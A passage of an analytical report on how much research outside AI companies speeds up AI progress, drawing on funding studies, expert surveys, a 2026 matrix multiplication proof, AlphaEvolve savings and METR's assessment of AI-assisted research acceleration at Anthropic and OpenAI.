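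The effects on AI will take longer to appear. Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers demographic groups* that the cancellations hit early-career scientists hardest, but they note that the available data can't establish later effects. About half of NSF grants take more than two years to produce half of their eventual papers, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026). Many of the papers lost to the 2026 shortfall would therefore have appeared in 2028 or later, and companies would have needed more time to adopt anything useful in them.

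### From patents and productivity to AI capability

To apply any of these results to AI, we need a chain of steps from a research budget to the date of a capability.

| Step | Best evidence | Measured for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| More funding produces more research and more trained people | Babina and colleagues, Gross and colleagues | No, mainly for other fields |
| More research leads companies to invent more | Azoulay and colleagues | No, only for drugs and biotechnology |
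| Trained people start or join AI companies | Gofman and Jin | Partly, for startups but not leading AI labs |
| Outside research makes chips or AI methods better than they would otherwise be | Citations and histories of methods | No, these show the route but not the size of the effect |
| More efficient methods and chips raise capability | Benchmark scores and training experiments | Yes, with wide uncertainty |
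| Higher effective compute brings a capability forward | Growth rate of effective compute | Yes, by calculation |

The unmeasured steps can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. Suppose the elasticity of 0.2 from Fieldhouse and Mertens applies to both hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. If the stock of outside science grows by 5 percent a year, an extra year of science raises each by about 1 percent, and effective compute by about 2 percent. At the growth rates in the 55-day example, AI would then arrive less than three days sooner.

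We could instead use their finding that government research accounts for a fifth of productivity growth. If outside science supplies a fifth of the growth in chips and algorithms, the same extra year brings AI forward by about 40 days. The two results differ so much because business productivity usually grows by a percent or two a year, while algorithmic efficiency in the example triples. If we use the elasticity, we assume that nearly all of this extra speed comes from something else, presumably in-house research, whereas using the share assumes that a fifth of it comes from outside science. We can't tell from the natural experiments which assumption is better.

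The delay before research raised business productivity isn't a reliable guide to the delay for AI either. With the same delay, science funded today would have no effect on an AI capability five years away, but two of the seven university methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were less than a year old. The fastest research could therefore affect AI much sooner than an average over all government research implies.

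### How to measure the missing step

The most useful new study would measure how much outside research improves AI methods. It would have to compare projects rather than companies, because AI companies can all read a new paper on the day it appears, which leaves no unaffected company to compare against.

A lottery for computing power could make this possible. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent national computing resource for AI research, and according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* the centre is still working out how that resource will operate. Suppose 1,000 university teams with good enough proposals apply for computing time to work on better training methods. The centre has room for only half, so it chooses them at random. The winners get a few hundred advanced chips for a year, and the others continue with the computing power they already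 have. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be equally promising on average.

Three years later, independent testers would add each team's best published method to the best public recipe for training a language model. They would train models of several sizes with and without the method, and measure how much compute it saves. They would use a current recipe because a new method will save nothing if somebody else has already found an equivalent one, and they would test several sizes because some methods help only large models. Teams that published nothing would count as zero, so that the winners don't look better merely because their failures are missing.

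The difference between winners and losers would be the effect of computing power on academic AI research. Testers would also have to combine the successful methods in one model, since separate gains often overlap, and could then convert the total gain into time. At the growth rates in the 55-day example, each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about a day and a half if leading companies adopt the methods.

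Adoption would be hard to study directly because so few methods succeed. If one winning team in 100 and one losing team in 200 produced something that leading developers used, the lottery would yield about five successes among the winners and two or three among the losers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many companies also keep their methods secret, so researchers could track adoption only in models with published designs. Measuring compute savings for every team gives more information, though a few very good ideas might still account for most of the total.

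Such a lottery would test only the academic AI route. To study chips, economists could repeat the NIH design with borderline grant applications in semiconductor physics and materials science, measuring chipmakers' patents first and the performance of later chips second. NSF programme officers have more freedom than the NIH to fund projects out of rank order, so the cutoff would be less sharp unless they agreed to draw lots among close cases. Results on chip performance might take a decade or more.

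## What AI researchers and forecasters believe drives progress

Experiments like these would take years, so this section looks at what people who work on AI already believe. Surveys usually ask them when AI will reach some level of ability, and seldom ask what makes it advance. One series of surveys includes questions about causes, but none of those questions separates scientific research outside AI companies from research inside them.

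### Half as much of each input

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked some respondents to its 2016, 2022 and 2023 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI to imagine that one thing about the past decade had been different. In one version, "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research", for instance 500 researchers instead of 1,000 of the same quality. It then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

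Other versions halved the work on training data, the funding of academic and industry labs, or progress in algorithms. In the hardware version, the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the order of the answers in 2023.

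| Input reduced over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 | Effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% | Among the two smallest |
| Fall in hardware cost | 50% | 60% | Largest |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 40% | 35% | In between |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% | Among the two smallest |

All respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people, 21 percent of those contacted, responded in 2016, and that 82 percent of them worked in academia. Only 59 to 71 people answered each question about inputs in 2016, so small differences between that year's medians mean little. The 2022 survey received 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent. For the 2023 survey, described in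 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at six venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

Researchers gave their opinions about the decade before each survey, and none of their answers cover the years since 2023. Their opinions may also have changed between the last two surveys, since algorithms fell from joint second place to near the bottom. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those surveys, which may have persuaded some researchers that computing power mattered more than they had thought.

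The 2023 answers were fairly even across the five inputs, which Grace and colleagues see as evidence against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. But the hardware question covered only the price of computing. Companies also got more compute by spending more, and respondents could express that only through the funding question. That question gave the example of a lab with $20 million a year, while Anthropic now spends hundreds of times that amount on compute in a single quarter.

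The hardware answers are also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of effective compute. If we measure progress by the logarithm of effective compute and assume that cheaper hardware was the only source of progress, a 5-fold fall in cost instead of a 20-fold one would have cut progress by 46 percent. The median respondent in 2022 said 60 percent. With the growth rates in the 55-day example, and with spending and algorithms unchanged, the loss would be only about 5 percent. Some respondents may have thought that companies would never have spent so much on AI if chips had stayed expensive. Others may not have used logarithms, since the question included a calculation that gives 75 percent.

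The medians are not shares of progress, since the 2022 figures add up to 220 percent. The total exceeds 100 percent partly because the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, hardware and data, and researchers produce the algorithms.

### What the answers imply for outside science

The question about researcher effort is the most relevant to whether science speeds up AI progress. If halving the effort reduces progress by 25 percent, the elasticity of progress with respect to researcher effort is about 0.4. The median answer in 2016 implies an elasticity of about 0.5. Both figures imply strongly diminishing returns to researcher effort.

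To estimate the effect of scientific research from this, we need to know what share of the effort came from outside the companies. If it was half, an extra year's worth of outside AI research, done within one year, would raise total effort by 50 percent. With the 2022 median, progress would be about 18 percent faster that year, which would bring AI forward by 67 days. If outsiders supplied a fifth of the effort, the same calculation gives 29 days.

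Both results are in the same range as the 55-day example, but they support it only weakly. The calculation includes only AI research, so it leaves out physics, mathematics and the science behind chips. It also treats a university researcher as equal to a company researcher with far more computing power. Above all, the respondents never said how they would divide the effort between universities and companies, and the result depends heavily on that.

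### Whether scaling is enough

AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

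Many respondents thought the missing part was symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic. Sixty-two percent said such techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. But only about 55 percent of the sample chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and most of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. The report's panel of 24 researchers separately listed weaknesses in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

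AI has since improved a lot in some of these areas. In the summer of 2025, researchers described systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

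Whether this counts against the 76 percent depends on what "current approaches" meant. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and on tasks whose answers a computer can quickly check, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Companies were already training models this way when the AAAI report came out, so much of the progress since then probably came from pushing known methods further. That makes the respondents' pessimism look less justified than it did in early 2025. They could still be right about AGI, because a system can excel at mathematics and still learn poorly from experience. Proof checkers are also symbolic programs, so AI's success in mathematics doesn't fully refute people who expected symbolic methods to matter.

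The AAAI question was about whether scaling is sufficient, not how fast AI will advance, but it matters for estimating how much science speeds up AI progress. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, its date depends on when somebody has that idea. An extra year of outside science might then bring AGI forward by several years or not at all, and an average such as 55 days would describe the effect badly. The 76 percent did not say where they expected the missing ideas to come from, and company researchers could also find them.

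### Compute, people or ideas

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI taking over AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Researchers raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5, though some who did not mention data may still have thought it important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that after 2028, the supply of internet data is likely to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

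One company researcher also called human time "a very key constraint on progress", and expected this constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even human experts with decades of experience have trouble telling which is which.

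These answers fit the earlier example of a backlog of untested ideas. In that example, more papers help AI companies only if they contain better ideas than the backlog does or make it easier to choose what to test.

Company researchers mostly told Field and colleagues they saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

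Earlier surveys give a mixed picture of how much compute matters. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51 percent of participants thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of AI progress. The rest expected a smaller gain, so they must have thought that something else would limit progress. When CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers about their own projects, more named talent than compute as the limiting factor in choosing what to work on. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. But most AI projects are far smaller than a leading language model, so a compute shortage that hardly affects the typical project could still limit the most advanced ones.

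Data from AI companies have not settled whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to figures from four companies and got opposite results.

### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents have to imagine a decade with half as many AI researchers, and they can't find out later whether their answers were right. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 percent to the researcher-effort question would mean that if 1,000 researchers achieve a great deal, 500 would achieve nothing.

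Wording can also change answers a lot. In the same survey, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave the probability that this would happen by certain years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The questions about inputs included sample answers, such as 50 and 20 for researcher effort, which may have drawn people towards those numbers.

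People may also overrate the kind of work they do. Academics know how many company papers cite university research, and company engineers know how much work it takes to make a published method run on thousands of chips. Field and colleagues found that academics said AI needs new concepts, while company staff said it needs more of what companies already do. We would expect this split if each group overrated its own contribution, but it could also come from real knowledge, because company staff see unpublished results. The 2016 survey doesn't fit a simple pattern of people overrating their own work, because most of its respondents were academics, yet they gave researcher effort the lowest median of the five inputs.

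The sample is another, perhaps smaller, weakness. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Seniority made little difference to respondents' views on how AI will turn out, but the page does not compare senior and junior respondents' views on what causes progress.

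Forecasting records don't yet give us reason to trust one of the main camps more than another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected very powerful AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can also agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about what produces them.

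### A question that would separate outside science

"Researcher effort" in the AI Impacts survey covers universities and companies together, and the funding question explicitly includes both. A better question would change only outside science and ask for an answer in months:

> How many months later would AI have reached its present level if everyone outside the AI companies had done half as much research, in every field, from 2017 to 2026? The AI companies would have had the same budgets, but would have had to work with the papers, graduates and chips that this slower science produced.

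Halving ten years of research removes five years' worth, so dividing the answer by five gives a rough estimate of one year's science effect. A respondent who agreed with the 55-day example would answer about nine months, while one who thought that AI companies hardly depend on outside science would answer close to zero. The question holds company budgets fixed because respondents would otherwise have to guess how slower science affects the whole economy, which few AI researchers know much about.

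A second version would halve research inside the companies and leave outside science alone. Survey organisers could ask academics, company staff and chip engineers about both versions, and report each group's answers separately. If academics predicted long delays under the first version and short ones under the second, and company staff predicted the opposite, at least one group would be misjudging its own importance. Similar answers from all three groups would be much more convincing than a single median.

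Questions about the future would be closer to what funders need to know, but a large imaginary change in the past is easier to judge. METR (2025) tried conditional questions about the future in a pilot with eight AI forecasting specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. It asked, for example, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Organisers could similarly ask when a capability will arrive if outside science runs 10 percent faster from now on. In the 55-day example, however, five years of this faster science would bring the capability forward by only 27 days, and hardly anyone can forecast AI to within a month.

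The organisers should also include some questions whose answers they can check. Before the next detailed report on an open model comes out, respondents could predict what a count like Barnett's will find about how many of the model's methods came from universities and how old those methods are. People who predicted well would have shown that they know where AI companies get their methods, though they could still be wrong about the counterfactual.

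## What AI developers' own research shows

Surveys show what people think speeds up AI, but we can also check whether a particular discovery has sped up AI development. Mathematics is a good test case because one of the most striking results of 2026 concerns the operation that accounts for most of the computation in neural networks.

### A proof about matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and running or training a neural network mostly means multiplying large matrices. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof about how the amount of computation needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. OpenAI stated that it had formalised the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result and its history.

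Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the method taught in school takes n^3 multiplications, n for each of the n^2 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. He cut each matrix into four blocks and combined them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though this required more additions. Using the same method to multiply the blocks, and again for the smaller blocks inside them, reduces the total to about n^2.81.

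The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach. By 2024, mathematicians had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and other researchers have since confirmed this bound with their own proofs. According to OpenAI's November paper, the exponent is exactly 9/4.

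For n = 10,000, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, which is a thousand times smaller. (Strassen's method would save a factor of about six.) At the growth rates in the 55-day example, speeding up all of AI training a thousandfold would be worth about 2.7 years of progress. But training also involves other work. If matrix multiplication takes 90 percent of the time, eliminating that time would speed up training only tenfold, which is worth a little under eleven months.

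None of this gain is available in practice, because the exponent leaves out the constant in front. If the new method needs C × n^2.25 operations, it beats the school method only when n is larger than C^(4/3). The two methods break even at n = 10,000 if C is 1,000, and at n = 100 million if C is a million. Storing one matrix of that larger size at two bytes per number would take 20 petabytes. The main matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model are about 16,000 to 53,000 numbers wide.

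The real constants are much larger than a million, judging by how the explicit algorithms work. OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but didn't give one. Two papers gave explicit algorithms before the end of the month: Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

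Pass starts with a trick for multiplying one polynomial by many others. He subtracts a shifted copy of each of the others from the one before it, and multiplies only the differences. When he adds up the results with the right shifts, the middle terms cancel, leaving the first and last products with a gap of zeros between them. He fits part of one more product into the gap, so c multiplications yield c + 2 results, one of them partial. Applying the trick in many variables at once turns this small saving into a large one, and eventually into a recipe like Strassen's.

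The exponent that Pass can approach depends on c. His formula gives 2.69 for c = 3, about 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100. So the construction has to reach c = 10 to beat the record from before OpenAI's work. Even then, it gets close to that exponent only with many variables and rounds of repetition, which make the recipe enormous. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that outperform others only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have.

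Even with a smaller constant, the time needed to move data would limit the speedup. For n = 10,000 with 16-bit numbers, an Nvidia H100 chip takes about 2 milliseconds to multiply two matrices by the school method. Reading the matrices from memory and writing the answer back takes about 0.18 milliseconds, so the chip would be only about eleven times faster even if the arithmetic took no time. Methods like Strassen's also create many intermediate blocks, which means more data to move. AI chips have dedicated circuits for ordinary multiplication of small blocks, but the extra additions in these methods have to run on slower, general-purpose circuits. Adding blocks before multiplying them also increases rounding errors, which is a problem when companies already train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers to save time.

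Maier writes that the result would not change practical computing, and no AI company has reported using it. Even Strassen's method, now 57 years old, is rarely used in AI. The main theorem of the November paper also limits future gains from this kind of mathematics. Under this theorem, multiplying two matrices of size n takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. At n = 10,000, that is about 500 million, a saving of at most 2,000-fold over the standard method. Great progress on a famous problem in the mathematics closest to AI has thus had no measurable effect so far on how soon any AI capability arrives.

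### Savings inside Google

Google DeepMind got much more practical use out of AlphaEvolve, a less spectacular system it announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. But Google's savings came from changes to its own software. The last column below uses the growth rates from the 55-day example to convert DeepMind's figures into time.

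| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured saving | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Code for matrix multiplication in training Gemini, Google's main AI model | Code 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | About 1.5 days |
| Rules for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power | About 1 day, if AI gets its full share |
| Low-level code for attention | Up to 32.5% faster | Unknown, since it depends on how much time attention takes |
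| An arithmetic circuit in a future AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | None, because other design software caught the same flaw |

The 23 percent gain came from a better way of dividing large matrices into pieces that fit the chip's memory, with no change in the number of multiplications. Since training got only 1 percent faster, this code must have taken about 5 percent of the training time, so even a perfect version could not have saved more than about 5 percent.

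A gain of a day or two is small, but it went into use quickly, and similar gains can add up. DeepMind also reported that tuning such code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks or more of expert work. DeepMind could do this because Google owns the chips, the training code and the tests. A university group might have found the same way of dividing up matrices, but without access to Gemini's code, it could not have known that this part was worth improving.

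The two cases differ more in who can check and use an improvement than in how clever it is. In-house researchers can choose problems whose solution will make the next model cheaper. Outside researchers mostly choose problems for other reasons, and the mathematics that interests them may be useless on a real chip. But in-house research can also produce pure science with no effect on AI, as OpenAI's proof shows.

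### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's research is going overall, which can't be worked out from individual savings like Google's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

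METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

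METR guesses that AI's help with research explains about 80 percent of the current speed-up, partly because it ruled out the main alternative. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that Anthropic's progress might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR had access to the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

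A change in training methods is harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first such model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's comparison period. The months before that may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, and METR lists a slow historical rate among the ways its estimate could be too high. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

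Even with a speed-up of this size, much of AI progress would still come from other causes. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI explains 80 percent of the rise, the added help from AI accounts for about 38 percent of today's pace. The other 62 percent comes from whatever drove progress before, including more compute, better data, human researchers and outside science, plus anything else that changed in late 2025. METR did not try to separate these causes.

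Anthropic could have made such a separation easier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers would most want those two things to judge whether outside science still matters. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

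Outsiders have some reason not to rely on company summaries. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

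Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The company evidently believes that knowing its methods would help competitors who already have plenty of computing power, so ideas must matter a good deal alongside scale. But these ideas were developed in-house, and secrecy keeps them from university researchers as well as competitors.

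### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's published measurements of its own research cover activity more than results. Its researchers hand tasks to agents, AI systems that work through many steps by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that would take four to eight hours.

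Some of that rise may not be due to better models, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period and researchers may have learned what to delegate. The average also combines very different results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Those coding tasks will delay any project that needs both kinds of work.

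In October the company's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, had objected to a similar figure in September, arguing that running time does not measure discoveries or improvements in models. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much running time as one that spends the night finding a better training method.

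OpenAI also cautioned in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. Such answers are hard to interpret because respondents don't have to make the trade. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier evidence that people misjudge their own speed-up.

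The most relevant evidence for the science effect is in interviews with researchers about where OpenAI's ideas came from. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, while others complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". The interviews cover only selected ideas, so they can't be used to calculate shares like those in Barnett's catalogue. They also don't trace the human ideas further back, and some may have started in university papers.

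### Choosing the right experiment

The agents' poor judgement would be a serious limit if AI companies have more ideas than they can test. Better research judgement would then help more than faster programming, but figures on completed tasks and running time don't measure it.

If agents in the earlier backlog example became twice as good as people at choosing what to test, companies would find four useful methods a year instead of two, and the 20 good ideas in the backlog would last five years instead of ten. New ideas from outside would add little until the backlog ran out. They could become valuable soon after that, unless AI systems had learned to produce enough ideas themselves.

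### The longer loop through other sciences

METR and OpenAI both measured a short loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI. In a longer loop, AI could speed up physics, materials science or chip science, and the results could later produce better AI. Science outside AI could contribute to self-sustaining acceleration only through this longer loop.

In the 55-day example, the longer loop, which runs through hardware, is weaker even if AI is equally good at hardware and algorithms research. The logarithm of effective compute grows by 2.60 a year, of which algorithms contribute 1.10 and hardware price-performance contributes 0.34. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore speed up the growth of effective compute by 42 percent, while doubling the rate of hardware progress would speed it up by 13 percent, and only after new chips had been designed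 and manufactured.

The best evidence for a longer loop comes from chip design, where the path back to AI is shortest. Since 2020, Google has used DeepMind's AlphaChip system to help arrange the components on several generations of its AI chips. Chip researchers outside Google who tried to reproduce the published method found that conventional software did about as well. DeepMind replied that these researchers had skipped the preliminary training that the method needs. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it helps, but doesn't show how much. Arranging components is also more engineering than new science.

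The evidence is weaker for materials. In 2023, a DeepMind system called GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the published results and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. To be used in chips, a crystal predicted to be stable must also have a useful property, and manufacturers must be able to make it cheaply and fit it into their production process.

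A paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at first seemed to fill this gap with the best measurement of AI's effect on materials research. It reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials after getting an AI tool. But in May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data, so the finding can't be used as evidence.

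AI's clearest success in natural science is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Many biologists use it every day. But a better understanding of proteins has no obvious way to speed up AI except through economic growth, the slowest of the five routes. The matrix multiplication proof is on a subject much closer to AI, but the result doesn't help. In a complete longer loop, AI would speed up a science and that science would speed up AI. So far, nobody has measured both parts in one case.

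### Could AI slow science down?

AI might even slow science, which could in turn slow AI progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, raise the first possibility in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of scientific papers rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. If this is right, a technology that mainly helps people write papers may not bring more progress.

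Narayanan and Kapoor say that using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. In their view, scientific progress is limited by attention and understanding. Scientists can read only so much, so in a crowded field they rely on well-known work and tend to miss new ideas. Because their careers depend on publishing, they also have an incentive to choose safe topics. AI makes papers easier to produce, which makes the crowding worse.

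They also worry that good predictions can replace good theories. Astronomers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding more circles to the planets' paths. A neural network could also make accurate predictions while the underlying theory is wrong, which would give scientists less reason to look for a better one. Many scientists also use machine learning badly. Narayanan and Kapoor have documented hundreds of papers with a mistake called leakage, where information about the answers gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is.

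A study of about 41 million papers by Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues supports part of this argument. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics they studied was nearly 5 percent narrower. Ambitious scientists may take up AI earlier, so the threefold difference is probably not all due to AI. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

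But discoveries getting harder to make could also explain the paradox. If so, progress would have slowed a great deal without the 500-fold increase in papers, and more research would still help. The economists' evidence that industries need ever more research to keep growing steadily fits this explanation at least as well as it fits crowding, though both may be true.

AI can also help people check and understand research. It can search old papers, find mistakes and repeat calculations, and Narayanan and Kapoor want more work on such uses. OpenAI's mathematics gives an idea of how that might go. The Rundown AI reports that the company released a large collection of results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It revised another fourteen, also on 7 October. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of flood of material that needs checking. Yet the work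 on matrices went well. OpenAI states that it has formalised the November result for a proof checker, and other mathematicians re-proved the October bound within weeks, in simpler and more general forms. Human understanding followed quickly because several experts thought the problem important enough to drop other work for it, which they could not do for hundreds of results at once.

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but most sciences have no equivalent. A prediction about a new material has to be tested in a laboratory, and a claim about a new drug has to be tested on patients. AI companies are closer to mathematics because they can measure directly whether their code runs faster or a model's benchmark score goes up. They can also use a result without waiting for anyone else to read a paper about it. So AI could speed up AI research a lot while doing little for the rest of science,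 which would make in-house research more important relative to outside science.

### What automation does to the value of outside science

Outside science saves AI companies less time when their in-house research is faster, as the growth models implied. If all AI companies now improved their models twice as fast as in the 55-day example, outside science would save them only about 27 days, unless they also got twice as much out of the same science.

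AI companies might get more out of published research. Until recently, an engineer had to read a paper, rewrite its method for the company's code and run the tests, and most papers weren't worth the trouble. Agents that can do several hours of such work make it easy to try a method from an obscure university group, and better research taste helps to pick the right one. This also shortens the research lag. But the same agents make it easy to test ideas from the company's own models, which have access to records of the methods the company has already tried. University researchers don't have those records, so as companies publish less, more university work will repeat what companies already know.

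Some outside science could instead become more valuable, because speeding up one step of a job makes it more useful to speed up the others. If a typical experiment at an AI company takes ten days of programming and ten days of running on chips, chips that are twice as fast cut the total from 20 days to 15, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. If agents have already reduced the programming to one day, the same chips cut the total from 11 days to 6, and research goes 1.83 times as fast. Automation therefore makes better chips, and the physics and materials science behind them, much more valuable.

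It is unclear whether AI companies are near that point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked closely at the supply of chips for experiments or how close that supply might be to its limit.

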